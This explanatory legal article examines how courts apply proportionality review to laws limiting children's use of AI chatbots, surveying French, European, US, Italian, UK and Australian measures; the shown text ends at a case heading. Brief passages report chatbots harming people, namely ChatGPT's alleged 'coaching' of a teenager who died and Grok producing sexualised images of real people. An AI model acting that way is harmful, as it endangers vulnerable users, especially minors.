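# How constitutional proportionality review limits child-protection rules for AI chatbots

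## What does a court ask when a law limits children's use of chatbots?

Most European courts use proportionality review to decide whether a law may limit a fundamental right. Judges ask whether the law pursues a legitimate aim and whether the limit is suitable, necessary and proportionate to that aim, rather than whether the law is wise. They developed this method in cases on older subjects, such as confiscated books and publication bans, and now apply it to laws on what people under 18 may do online.

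Chatbots are a recent subject of child-protection laws. A chatbot is a program that answers its user in ordinary language. A general-purpose chatbot handles many tasks, such as homework, search and advice, while a companion chatbot simulates a friendship, a romance or another personal relationship. One product can do both, which makes the two types hard to define separately in law. A law that protects children from either type can affect freedom of expression, which covers receiving information as well as speaking. It can also affect privacy, because a service needs some idea of which users are children before it can treat them differently.

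### Three kinds of rule

A law that bars everyone under 16 from companion chatbots sets an age limit. A law requires age assurance if it makes the provider inspect an identity document, or estimate the user's age from their face, before the first conversation. Other rules govern the conversation itself. A content duty might require the provider to stop its chatbot from describing methods of suicide to a minor, and a design duty might require it to end a minor's session after an hour.

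Legislators tend to combine several measures in one bill. In January 2026 the Conseil d'Etat, which advises the French government and parliament on bills and is also the country's highest administrative court, examined a bill on social networks by the deputy Laure Miller. According to its *Avis sur une proposition de loi visant à protéger les mineurs* (2026), the bill would have barred children under 15 from the networks and required the networks to check ages by methods that met the media regulator's standard. It would also have disabled older minors' accounts between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m., and added advertising for means of suicide to the illegal material that hosting companies must help to combat.

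Distinguishing these kinds of rule matters because they burden different people. An age limit denies a child the whole service, including its harmless parts. Age assurance also burdens adults. A content duty changes what a child can read, while a session limit leaves all the content available for less time. An age limit also requires age assurance, even if the legislature doesn't mention checks. France's Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel), which can strike down a statute before its promulgation or, on referral from a court, afterwards, drew that inference in *Décision n° 2026-911 DC* (2026). The decision struck down a social media ban for under-15s and reasoned that a ban on minors means every user, including adults, must prove their age.

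### The steps of the review

Suppose a parliament bans under-16s from using companion chatbots, and somebody challenges the law. The court first asks whether the law interferes with a protected right. The threshold is low. The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights, explains in its guide to the case-law on expression that almost any "formality, condition, restriction or penalty" can count as an interference. It found one when a Swedish ruling prevented people from receiving satellite broadcasts, so losing access is enough, even for someone who never wanted to publish anything. Companies also have the right to freedom of expression, so a provider can complain in its own name. A general allegation that a law has a "chilling effect" is not enough without a specific situation in which the effect occurred.

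The court next asks whether the restriction has a legal basis clear enough for people to foresee what the law demands of them, with a lawyer's help if need be. The European Court of Human Rights tolerates a good deal of vagueness, since rules have to keep pace with events, and it expects businesses to take particular care in assessing their legal risks. But in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), it doubted that a rule on solo demonstrations was clear enough, because the rule depended on the use of "quickly (de)assembled objects" and gave no criteria for identifying them. A statute that covered any software that "seems human" would be open to the same objection. French law also requires the statute itself to contain legal safeguards for the right, which it may not leave to companies or later decrees.

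Protecting children is nearly always a legitimate aim, but a law does not have a legitimate aim just because the state says it protects children. The European Audiovisual Observatory describes *Macatė v. Lithuania*, a case about a book of six fairy tales, two of which showed marriages between people of the same sex. Distribution stopped for a time and then resumed with a label warning that the contents could harm children. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that keeping such information from children had no legitimate aim. A court reviewing a chatbot law should therefore look at exactly what the state wants to keep from children. Preventing a chatbot from encouraging self-harm is clearly a legitimate aim, but preventing it from answering a 15-year-old's questions about same-sex relationships probably is not.

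Under the suitability test, a court asks whether the law can advance its aim. The law need not achieve the aim completely, so most laws pass, but critics of age limits do challenge them on this ground. In Verfassungsblog's interview *Just the Illusion of Protection* (2026), Friederike Wapler, a professor of public law and legal philosophy at Mainz, expects younger children to get round a social media ban and hide their use from adults. Wapler also expects platforms to have less reason to invest in child protection once children are officially excluded. If so, a ban would leave children who evade it worse off than before. To win on suitability, though, a challenger would have to show that this harm cancels out the protection of children who comply, and Wapler gave reasons but no measurements.

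Most disputes are about necessity, meaning whether a less restrictive measure would serve the aim as well. In *Women On Waves v. Portugal* (2009), a ministerial order had kept a ship of campaigners for legal abortion out of Portuguese waters, and the Strasbourg judges pointed to milder measures that the authorities could have taken. The Conseil d'Etat reasoned similarly about the Miller bill. It proposed that the government ban by decree only those networks that endanger under-15s, and that parents be free to authorise the rest and to cap the daily time a child spends there. It called such a cap an "at least partial" alternative to the night curfew. A government will rely on that qualification, because a milder measure defeats the law only if it works as well, and a cap does not protect children whose parents forget to set it.

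At the European Court of Human Rights, governments can also defend an age limit as a general measure, which applies to everyone in a class regardless of individual circumstances. In *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), which concerned a ban on political advertising in broadcasting, the Court said that it would mainly examine the legislative choices behind such a measure, including how carefully parliament and the national courts had considered the need for it. The more convincing the general justification, the less weight the Court gives to hardship in an individual case. An age limit that parliament had properly debated would therefore not fail just because it restricted one unusually mature 15-year-old. The judgment helps a government much less if parliament chose 16 because a neighbouring country had.

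In the last step, called balancing or proportionality in the strict sense, the judge weighs how much the law advances its aim against how much it restricts the right. The judge considers the restriction's breadth and duration. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against an Austrian injunction on showing a painting because it had no limit in time or place. The judge also considers the quality of the reasons for the restriction. The Conseil d'Etat gave the French curfew some credit for treating older teenagers more gently than younger children, but still found it disproportionate because the bill's supporters had not documented why it should run from ten at night to eight in the morning.

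### Where the steps stand in the European texts

None of the three European texts states all these steps explicitly. France's Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen dates from 1789. Its Article 11 lets every citizen speak, write and print freely, subject to answering for abuses in cases defined by statute. The article mentions neither proportionality nor the internet, but the Constitutional Council interprets it, given the present state of communications, as including the freedom to use online public communication services and to express oneself there. The Council accepts only limits that are necessary, suitable ("adaptées") and proportionate to their objective.

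Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and Article 10 protects expression. The first paragraph of each article states the right, and the second states when a public authority may interfere with it. The phrase "necessary in a democratic society" in the second paragraph covers the last three steps. The European Court of Human Rights takes "necessary" to mean less than indispensable but more than useful, reasonable or desirable. It also leaves each state some room for its own judgment, called a margin of appreciation, which is wider or narrower depending on the subject.

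The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (2012) sets out the conditions for limiting any of its rights in one clause, Article 52(1). One condition, which the other two texts do not spell out, is that a limit must respect the "essence" of the right, however good the reason for the limit. Under Article 52(3), Charter rights that correspond to Convention rights have the same meaning and scope, though Union law may protect them further.

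| Step | Article 11 of the 1789 Declaration, as now applied | Articles 8 and 10 of the European Convention | Article 52(1) of the EU Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | Loss of the freedom to use online services or speak there | "interference by a public authority" (8); "restrictions or penalties" (10) | "any limitation on the exercise of the rights" |
| Legal basis | A statute, under Article 34 of the Constitution | "in accordance with the law" (8); "prescribed by law" (10) | "provided for by law" |
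| Legitimate aim | Constitutional aims, among them public order and the child's best interests | A closed list, including health, morals and the rights of others | General interests of the Union, or the rights of others |
| Suitability | "adaptées" | No words of its own; judges consider it with the aim or with necessity | "genuinely meet" the objective |
| Necessity | "nécessaires" | "necessary in a democratic society" | "necessary" |
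| Balance | "proportionnées" | The same phrase, read as proportionate to the aim | "principle of proportionality", plus respect for the essence |

American judges ask similar questions, but they first classify the law to determine how demanding the test will be. A law that singles out speech for its content usually faces strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. A law that burdens speech for reasons unrelated to content usually faces intermediate scrutiny, under which it must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Both tests include recognisable versions of the aim, suitability and necessity steps. Neither has a separate final step in which the judge weighs the law's benefits against its harms, so the argument over which test applies often decides the case.

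### The rights on both sides

Children hold these rights themselves. Article 13 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989) gives every child the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds", through any medium the child chooses. A state may restrict this freedom only by law, and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, or public health or morals. Of these grounds, health best fits a rule meant to protect children from their own use of a chatbot. Article 17 adds a right of access to material from diverse sources, but also encourages guidelines to protect children from harmful material. The United States has signed the treaty but never ratified it, so these articles carry less legal weight in American courts than in French courts or the European Court of Human Rights.

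The "best interests of the child", which Article 3 of the treaty makes a primary consideration, can therefore count against a restriction as well as for it. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25* (2021), which interprets the treaty for the digital environment, expressly including artificial intelligence, tells states to weigh all of a child's rights when they assess those interests, including the rights to find information, to be safe from harm, and to have a say. The Committee had consulted 709 children in 28 countries, one of whom said that the internet can bring joy "when you are sad". Companion chatbots are marketed as offering similar comfort. A court would need evidence to decide whether they provide it, but it cannot treat a child's access to them as worthless.

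Parents also have rights at stake. Articles 5 and 18 of the treaty give them primary responsibility for a child's upbringing and the task of guiding the child in using his or her rights, in a manner consistent with the child's "evolving capacities". German constitutional law takes a similar approach. According to Wapler, a blanket ban on social media for minors would interfere with the parents' right as well as the child's, and a rigid age threshold would need especially strong reasons. The legislature would have to show that children below 14 or 16 typically lack the insight and support to use the services responsibly, or that use is highly likely to harm them.

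Parental authority also has limits. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child wants parents to respect a child's growing autonomy and privacy. A rule that leaves every decision to parents, or lets them read every conversation, may resolve one objection but raise another, especially when a teenager is asking a chatbot about something they cannot raise at home.

A law limiting children's use of chatbots can also affect adults, even if it does not mention them. Adults who must prove their age before using a chatbot give up some anonymity, and people tell or ask chatbots things they would not want tied to their name. An identity check can therefore engage both Article 8, which protects private life, and Article 10, which protects the freedom to receive information.

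But the state also has a duty to protect children, and it can breach the European Convention by doing too little. The leading authority is the European Court of Human Rights' *K.U. v. Finland* (2008). In March 1999 somebody placed an advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy, without his knowledge. It gave his age, a detailed physical description, a link to a page with his picture, and his telephone number with one digit wrong, and said he was looking for an intimate relationship with a boy his age or older. A man wrote to him offering to meet. The boy's father went to the police, but the internet provider refused to identify the customer who had placed the advertisement, because the law made telecommunications confidential. The Finnish courts could not order it to, because the statutes allowed disclosure only for certain offences, and calumny, the offence in question,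 was not one of them.

The judges found unanimously that Finland had violated the boy's right to respect for private life, and awarded him 3,000 euros. They reasoned that a criminal offence deters little if nobody can identify the offender. Internet users must have a guarantee of privacy and free expression, but that guarantee "cannot be absolute and must yield on occasion to other legitimate imperatives". The legislature had to reconcile these competing claims, and Finland had no framework for doing so until 2004.

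Governments that defend age limits can cite this judgment to show that states have an obligation to protect children online, but it gives them little support beyond that. The European Court of Human Rights left states a choice of means in principle, and said that the duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities or the legislature. Finland lacked a way to identify one suspect in a criminal investigation, and identifying one suspect is a much narrower measure than requiring every adult to prove their age. The wrongdoer was also a person, whereas a harmful chatbot reply may have no human author to prosecute, only a company that built and runs the system. General comment No. 25 is closer to that situation. It requires states to protect children from infringements of their rights by businesses, and recognises that a company can contribute to violence against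 children through the design and operation of its service. Courts may draw on such comments, but the comments do not bind courts as the treaty does.

### How a law reaches a court

In France, a law can be challenged after parliament has voted for it but before it is promulgated. The President, the Prime Minister, the president of either chamber, sixty deputies or sixty senators may refer the text to the Constitutional Council. The UK Human Rights Blog's *French Constitutional Council rules that measures to protect minors from social media* (2026) explains that the opposition usually relies on the groups of sixty. Citizens, companies and campaign groups cannot make such a referral. The process is quick. Deputies referred the social media ban on 23 and 24 July 2026, and the Council ruled on 14 August. The drawback of ruling so early is that the judges have only the text and the arguments before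 them, with no evidence yet of how many children evade the ban or how many adults give up at the age check.

A later challenge can draw on that experience. Once a French law is in force, a party to an ordinary lawsuit may argue that it violates a constitutional right. The question then goes to the Conseil d'Etat or the Cour de cassation, the highest court for civil and criminal cases, which decides whether to refer it to the Constitutional Council. A family could take this route, as could a chatbot company contesting a fine. The European Court of Human Rights can hear the case only after national remedies have run out. That can take years, and the boy in *K.U. v. Finland* was 22 when he won. The court can find a violation and award money, but it cannot annul a statute.

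In the United States, the companies usually sue before the law takes effect, often through a trade association, and ask a federal judge for a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends enforcement while the case proceeds. The judge considers whether the challengers are likely to win, whether they would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and whether the balance of hardship and the public interest favor an injunction. Because judges treat even a short loss of free speech as irreparable harm, the likelihood of winning usually decides the request. The judge is predicting the outcome from a partial record, however. An appeals court can lift the injunction, and the law may still survive at trial.

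## What do chatbot laws for children now require?

Most of the chatbot laws enacted so far let children keep using the service. They require the provider to make clear that the user is talking to a machine, and many also require a plan for users who mention suicide. Some set time limits or list things the chatbot must not tell a minor. Bans on use by minors are still mostly proposals. The best known is the GUARD Act, a bill in the United States Senate.

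The laws also differ in which products they cover. Some apply only to companion chatbots and others to every chatbot, and companies lobby over their scope. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that technology companies were trying to word state rules to exempt some of their key products.

### California's two statutes

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots. For users of any age, the operator must have a protocol to stop its chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. When the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also tell them that they are talking to AI, remind them periodically to take a break, and prevent sexually explicit material (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026). Users injured by a violation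 can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The statute excludes customer-service bots and some video game characters. A general-purpose chatbot that remembers its users and answers them warmly could meet this definition even if its maker sells it as a homework tool.

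SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, uses the same definition. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died in 2025. Senator Padilla's office, in *A Victory for Children*, attributes his death to "coaching by ChatGPT". ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot, so if courts read the definition narrowly, the law would not cover the product that prompted it. The bill's authors argued that more and more children use chatbots, and pointed to links with self-harm and suicide. Raine's parents, who supported the bill, said that children had been given companion chatbots with far too little protection. The state Senate passed the bill 39 to 0 and the Assembly passed it 64 to 4.

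The statute (text in CalMatters, 2026) gives operators two ways to handle users' ages. An operator can rely on the age bracket that a phone's operating system or app store sends to an app or, failing that, on a determination under another California law. Or it can skip the age check and give every user the protections meant for children. Adults would then avoid the check but have a child's time limits until the operator actually knew they were not children.

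Those limits default to one hour per session and two hours a day. Push notifications and memory between conversations are also off by default, although an operator that adds safeguards may allow memory for 16- and 17-year-olds. Only a parent with a linked account can change the defaults, so they stay in place for a 17-year-old whose parents never link one. Parents can also block a child under 16 from using the chatbot. The daily cap covers only one operator's chatbots, so a child who reaches it can switch to a competitor's.

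SB 1119 also requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of output to children. These include encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, discouraging breaks, and encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. An exception protects age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. Some items are easy to recognise, but operators will have to guess when praise becomes "excessive". A court may also treat the whole list as a restriction on speech.

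When there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm, the statute requires the operator to connect the child directly to a crisis line, or to notify a linked parent if this does not put the child at risk of serious harm, or both. Senator Padilla's office describes this as a duty to notify a parent, but the operator must do so only when it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed, and then only where practicable. This flexibility could help California defend the law, because a compulsory alert would intrude further on teenagers' privacy.

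Operators that allow children to use their companion chatbots must assess and reduce the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. They must also publish a child safety policy. Independent audits begin by 2029, though operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue need not comply until 2032. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, and families can sue over actual harm.

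An operator that bars children avoids most of these duties. It must still determine users' ages and publish how it does so, but it needs no parental controls, risk assessment or crisis protocol for children. Some companies may find it cheaper to exclude minors, and they would then be setting age limits that California's legislature never voted for. Newsom had a similar worry in 2025, when he vetoed an earlier bill, AB 1064, because its broad restrictions might have led to a total ban on minors' use.

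Other critics object to the methods. Ambrose (2026) wrote *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Ambrose supports parental controls and targeted safeguards against documented harms, but regards age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans as ineffective ideas borrowed from social media bills. SB 1119 includes the parental controls Ambrose recommends, but also content restrictions.

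The timetable also seems to leave a six-month gap. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties toward known minors, and California statutes passed in 2026 ordinarily take effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacement duties start on 1 July 2027. In between, operators would still need a suicide protocol, but the older rules on break reminders and sexual material would no longer apply.

### The GUARD Act and the other federal bills

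The GUARD Act would bar everyone under 18 from companion chatbots. Senator Josh Hawley introduced it in October 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 on 30 April 2026. Senator Hawley's office (2026) says in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* that the bill would protect children from sexual content, encouragement to self-harm and emotional companions.

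On 11 May, the committee reported an amended text of the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026). The bill would require anyone using an "AI companion", its term for a companion chatbot, to have an account. Companies would have to freeze existing accounts until users proved they were adults, verify new users, and repeat the check periodically. They could use identity documents, age information from a bank or app store, or another commercially reasonable method, but could not rely on just asking for a birth date. Parents could not consent on a child's behalf.

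The bill would also require every chatbot to disclose at the start of each conversation that it is not human, and to tell users regularly that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. It would make it an offence to offer any chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to commit suicide. Fines could reach $250,000 per offence, and civil penalties for breaking the ban, the age-check rules or the disclosure rules could reach the same sum per violation.

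Some criticism of the bill applies better to the 2025 version than to the amended one. The 2025 version required an account and an age check for every chatbot, and The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported fears that children would lose homework help and access to customer service. The committee limited those requirements to companion chatbots. The Record also described an age check before every conversation, but the amended bill requires periodic checks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that the bill offered no parental consent and no appeal for users whose age the system gets wrong, and the amendment added neither.

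The definition of a companion is narrower than before but still uncertain. In the amended text, which Bill Sponsor's *GUARD Act* (2026) reprints, the chatbot must simulate a sustained relationship or an emotional interaction. It must also do one of the following:

- show persistent affection, or engage in "interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user";
- have a persistent persona and present itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

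The words about emotional disclosures could cover a general-purpose chatbot that comforts a grieving teenager. A company facing $250,000 per violation might exclude minors from the whole product. EFF has predicted this kind of over-blocking.

As of early December 2026, the GUARD Act is still a bill on the Senate calendar, and it will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. In June the House passed one of its rivals, the KIDS Act, a wider package on children's online safety, by 267 votes to 117. Stanciuc (2026), in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, reported that the package omits a duty of care, a general duty on companies to guard minors against harm, which senators call essential. The package would require chatbots to remind users every three hours that they are talking to a machine.

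On 5 August a Senate committee sent its own Kids Online Safety Act to the floor (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The bill was one of four child-safety proposals the committee advanced that day, some of which concern chatbots (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Several senators have called the House package "toothless".

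Two narrower chatbot bills have also passed committee, Senator Ted Cruz's CHATBOT Act and Senator Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act. Mullin (2026) objects to the Cruz bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* because families differ in how they want to supervise a child. That objection also bears on any other law with compulsory parental controls. Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted proposed another bill in July. It would require parental safeguards and forbid chatbots to encourage self-harm or engage in romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

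### The other American states

State legislatures have moved faster than Congress. Five states passed chatbot laws in 2025. By August 2026, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 enacted laws in 15 states. Adding SB 1119 and two Tennessee laws listed in Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* brings the total to at least 19 laws in 16 states. Many more bills are pending or have failed. A later edition of the Future of Privacy Forum's tracker counts about 126 bills in 37 states. Democrats introduced 53 percent of the bills in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), and Republicans introduced 46 percent.

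Disclosure is the most common duty. Fourteen of the 16 laws that Gluck and Fryc list require some form of it, and 11 of those require reminders every three hours, at least for minors. Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii and Washington require hourly reminders for minors.

Laws that restrict how a chatbot relates to a child are rarer. Of the eight enacted state laws in a May 2026 table by Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for such laws, six protected users only from extreme harms. Georgia's and Washington's also dealt with manipulative features. According to the education news site K-12 Dive, Washington's law requires reasonable measures against sexually explicit content and prolonged emotional relationships with minors. It exempts tools made specifically for education, and Oregon's law has a similar exemption. Such exemptions make a law easier to defend as necessary because they leave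 children some of the most useful services.

Public Citizen classes only one bill in its table, Minnesota's HF 1991, as preventing minors from accessing chatbots, and that bill failed. Legislators have had more success with narrower bans. By August, New York's legislature had passed a bill on chatbots in toys.

A few states regulate every chatbot. Maine forbids using one to mislead consumers into thinking they are talking to a person, unless there is a clear notice. New Hampshire makes providers liable if their chatbots knowingly encourage a child toward sexual activity, drug use, self-harm or violence, and lets affected individuals sue. Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026) summarizes both laws. New Hampshire's will be hard to apply because a court would first have to decide whose knowledge counts when a chatbot is said to have acted "knowingly".

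Ambrose warns that differing state laws would complicate compliance without meaningfully protecting children. The GUARD Act would not remove these differences, because it would leave in place any state law that protects users at least as well as the Act does.

### Italy, the United Kingdom and Australia

Italy has the broadest age rule in force. Article 4 of its Law No. 132 of 2025 requires parental consent for children under 14 to use artificial intelligence technologies, not only chatbots, and for the resulting data processing. Children aged 14 to 17 can consent to the processing themselves if the information they receive is clear and accessible. The rule does not specify how to check a child's age or a parent's consent. It has no penalty of its own, although data-protection fines can apply. Italy's data-protection authority had already fined the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot,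 5 million euros in 2025 for failings that included the lack of age checks.

The United Kingdom is extending an existing law, the Online Safety Act 2023, to more chatbots. The Act applies to services on which users share content with one another, to search services and to providers of pornography. It therefore covers a chatbot that searches the web or lets users publish their own characters, but not one that only talks privately with a single user. In February 2026, after Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had produced sexualised images of real people, the government announced that it would close this gap by putting all chatbot providers under the Act's duties on illegal content. Those duties are narrower than the Act's separate duties to protect children from legal but harmful material, such as content that promotes eating disorders. Fines under the Act can reach £18 million or 10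 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Australia regulates chatbots through industry codes registered and enforced by its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. Codes that took effect for chatbots in March 2026 require services to keep under-18s from sexually explicit material and material on self-harm, suicide and disordered eating. Duties vary with the risk that a service will produce such material, and riskier services must use age assurance. Penalties can reach A$49.5 million. A chatbot that reliably avoids this material can remain open to children, so the codes give companies a reason to make the product safer for everyone instead of checking ages.

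### What EU law already covers

The European Union has no chatbot law for children, and its two main digital statutes cover the subject only in part. The Digital Services Act regulates services that carry or store information supplied by their users. A chatbot's reply comes from the provider's own system, so a stand-alone chatbot fits this scheme poorly. The Act can still apply in three situations:

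- A platform builds a chatbot into its service. The European Commission opened an investigation into Grok's deployment on X in January 2026.
- Users create chatbot characters and publish them for others, which makes the service a platform for those characters.
- The chatbot works as a search engine. The strictest duties begin at 45 million monthly users in the Union, and OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search function in 2025.

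Under Article 28 of the Act, platforms open to minors must take appropriate and proportionate measures to protect minors' privacy, safety and security. The same article does not require platforms to process extra personal data to find out whether a user is a minor. A government that wants compulsory age checks for chatbots will need another legal basis.

The AI Act covers chatbots directly but imposes lighter duties. Since February 2025, it has banned systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age in a way that distorts their behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A companion that pressured a lonely 12-year-old into spending money or self-harming might fall under the ban, but one that was merely absorbing probably would not. Since August 2026, providers have also had to ensure that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. Neither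 statute sets a minimum age. In November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI companions, with parental consent possible from 13, but its resolution is not binding.

France considered a narrower approach. An amendment during the January 2026 debate on social networks would have barred the networks from offering AI agents to minors. It would have blocked an assistant inside a messaging feed but left the same assistant available in its own app, so the amendment would have been hard to defend as a way of protecting children from chatbots in general.

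The main measures stood as follows in early December 2026.

| Law or bill | Age | Covered service | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | All; extra duties for known minors | Companion chatbots | Content and design: suicide protocol, disclosure, break reminders | Private claims: actual damages or $1,000 per violation | In force; SB 1119 deletes the duties toward known minors |
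| California SB 1119 | Under 18 | Companion chatbots | Age assurance or protections for all; time limits; 14 barred outputs; audits | $15,000 per affected child; private claims | Signed 10 September 2026; most duties from July 2027 |
| GUARD Act (US) | Under 18 | Companions for the ban and age checks; all chatbots for disclosures and offences | Age limit, age assurance, content duties | $250,000 per violation or offence | Senate bill, reported 11 May 2026 |
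| New Hampshire HB 143 | Children | All chatbots | Content: no knowing encouragement of harmful conduct | Private claims | In force since January 2026 |
| Italy, Law No. 132 of 2025 | Under 14 | All AI technologies | Age limit with parental exception | None of its own; data-protection fines | In force since October 2025 |
| UK Online Safety Act | All; extra duties for under-18s | User-to-user, search and pornography services | Content and design duties; age assurance for some material | £18 million or 10% of revenue | In force; extension to all chatbots announced February 2026 |
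| Australian industry codes | Under 18 | Chatbots, according to risk | Content duties and age assurance | A$49.5 million | Applied to chatbots since March 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Minors | Platforms and search engines, including built-in chatbots | Proportionate safety and privacy measures | 6% of worldwide turnover | In force |
| EU AI Act | All; age counts as a vulnerability | All chatbots | Ban on harmful exploitation; disclosure | €35 million or 7% of turnover | Ban since February 2025; disclosure since August 2026 |

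## Is a conversation with a chatbot protected expression?

Restricting a chatbot may not interfere with freedom of expression in the way that banning a newspaper does, because no person has written or chosen the chatbot's sentences. If those sentences fall outside the right, freedom of expression would not stop a legislature from keeping children away from companion chatbots, though the right to privacy would still limit the age checks.

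People who call a conversation with a chatbot protected expression may mean that the provider speaks through the model, that the user speaks to it, or that the user has a right to receive its replies. None of these claims gives rights to the software itself. The right to receive replies has the firmest basis, and it is enough to support a court challenge to most age limits and content duties.

### The provider, the user and the reply

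At a panel in Washington in September 2026, Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, argued that a company makes expressive choices when it selects training data and decides how funny its chatbot should be or how firmly it should contradict a user (transcript, NetCaucus 2026). That is plausible for the model's general character, but less so for a single reply, which the company does not read beforehand and often could not have predicted. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, said that some of what developers do is expressive but much of it is not. For instance, a notification that lures back a user who has been away for two days is hard to describe as an opinion.

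Providers also take a risk when they claim the replies as their own speech, because they will then struggle to disclaim responsibility for those replies in later cases. Currier (2026), in *Nobody needs AI to search the Internet*, quotes a news report on a preliminary German ruling that held Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries it shows with search results. The summaries had wrongly linked two publishers to scams, and Google did not correct them after a cease-and-desist letter. This liability does not prove that Google has a free-speech right in the summaries.

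The user's own speech is the easiest of the three to recognise as expression. A teenager who types a poem or a confession is expressing something, just as a diarist is, even if only software reads it. But a ban on chatbots leaves the teenager free to write the same words elsewhere. Barthold answered that people also have a right to the tools of speech, so a state that taxes a newspaper's ink and paper violates the First Amendment even if it censors nothing. The comparison works well for a student who drafts a speech with a chatbot, but less well for one who mainly wants company.

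The right to receive does not require the author to have rights. Barthold gave the example of Aristotle, who has no First Amendment rights but whose work Americans have a right to read. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, agreed that robots have no such rights and said the interests at stake belong particularly to users. However, Aristotle was a person with something to say, and opponents argue that a listener's right requires a human speaker.

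### Public communication or private correspondence in France

The Constitutional Council first derived online freedom from the 1789 Declaration in a ruling on copyright enforcement. This freedom extends to "services de communication au public en ligne" (online public communication services). In its August 2026 decision on the social media ban, the Council justified the freedom by citing how widespread these services have become and how important they are for democratic life and the expression of ideas.

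Article 1 of France's 2004 digital economy law defines online public communication as the transmission, at an individual's request, of digital data that is not private correspondence, by a process that lets sender and recipient exchange information. The Council does not have to interpret the Declaration of 1789 according to a statute, but it uses the same phrase as this one, so both sides in a chatbot case would start from the statutory definition.

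A chatbot's reply fits the first part well, since the user requests it, the service transmits it, and information passes in both directions. Correspondence ordinarily takes place between people, and search results are not regarded as correspondence even though a search engine also assembles them for one person's query. Anyone can use a general-purpose chatbot, and many people ask it about elections or test an argument on it, which is close to the Council's reason for protecting online services.

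The opposing argument is that text written for one reader, and accessible to nobody else, is not communication to the public. French law traditionally treats a message as private correspondence if it is meant only for one or more identified people. A companion chatbot may address its user by name and bring up what the user confided last week. The user's own messages look even more like letters. A romance with a fictional character is also hard to describe as part of "democratic life".

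The wording of the August decision gives a little support to a challenger's argument that the freedom extends beyond public communication. The Council criticised the ban for not exempting, among other things, "applications de communication en ligne", and it twice wrote of online communication services without the words "au public". But the ban applied only to platforms where users connect with one another and discover other people's content, so the Council had no reason to consider a service with one human participant. The shorter phrase may also be just an abbreviation.

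The Council would probably protect access to a general-purpose chatbot and to a platform where users publish characters for others. Protection for a purely private companion is less certain. Classing companion chats as private correspondence would help a government less than it might hope, because Article 11 of the Declaration protects the free communication of thoughts and opinions in general, and the Council protects the secrecy of correspondence as part of private life. The government would then find it harder to defend a duty to scan children's conversations for signs of self-harm. It would also still face the Council's objection to age checks without legal safeguards, which rests on privacy rather than expression.

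### The right to receive under Article 10

Article 10 of the European Convention raises fewer problems of definition. Its freedom to "receive and impart information and ideas" has no exception for private correspondence. In *Leander v. Sweden* (1987), the European Court of Human Rights said that this freedom basically stops a government from restricting information that others wish, or may be willing, to give. In *Autronic AG v. Switzerland* (1990), a case about a dish antenna that picked up Soviet television, it applied Article 10 to the means of reception as well as the content. A provider that opens its chatbot to 15-year-olds is willing to give them the chatbot's replies, even though no employee chose the words.

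A government could object that nobody wrote the chatbot's answer, whereas people produced the police file in *Leander* and the broadcasts in *Autronic*. But that reasoning would also remove protection from automatic translations and earthquake alerts, which readers can need as much as newspaper articles. A companion chatbot's declarations of love are harder to call information, but they resemble fiction, which Article 10 protects, and a user who exchanges lines with an invented queen is taking part in a story. The Strasbourg judges would therefore probably find an interference and concentrate on whether it was necessary.

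### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

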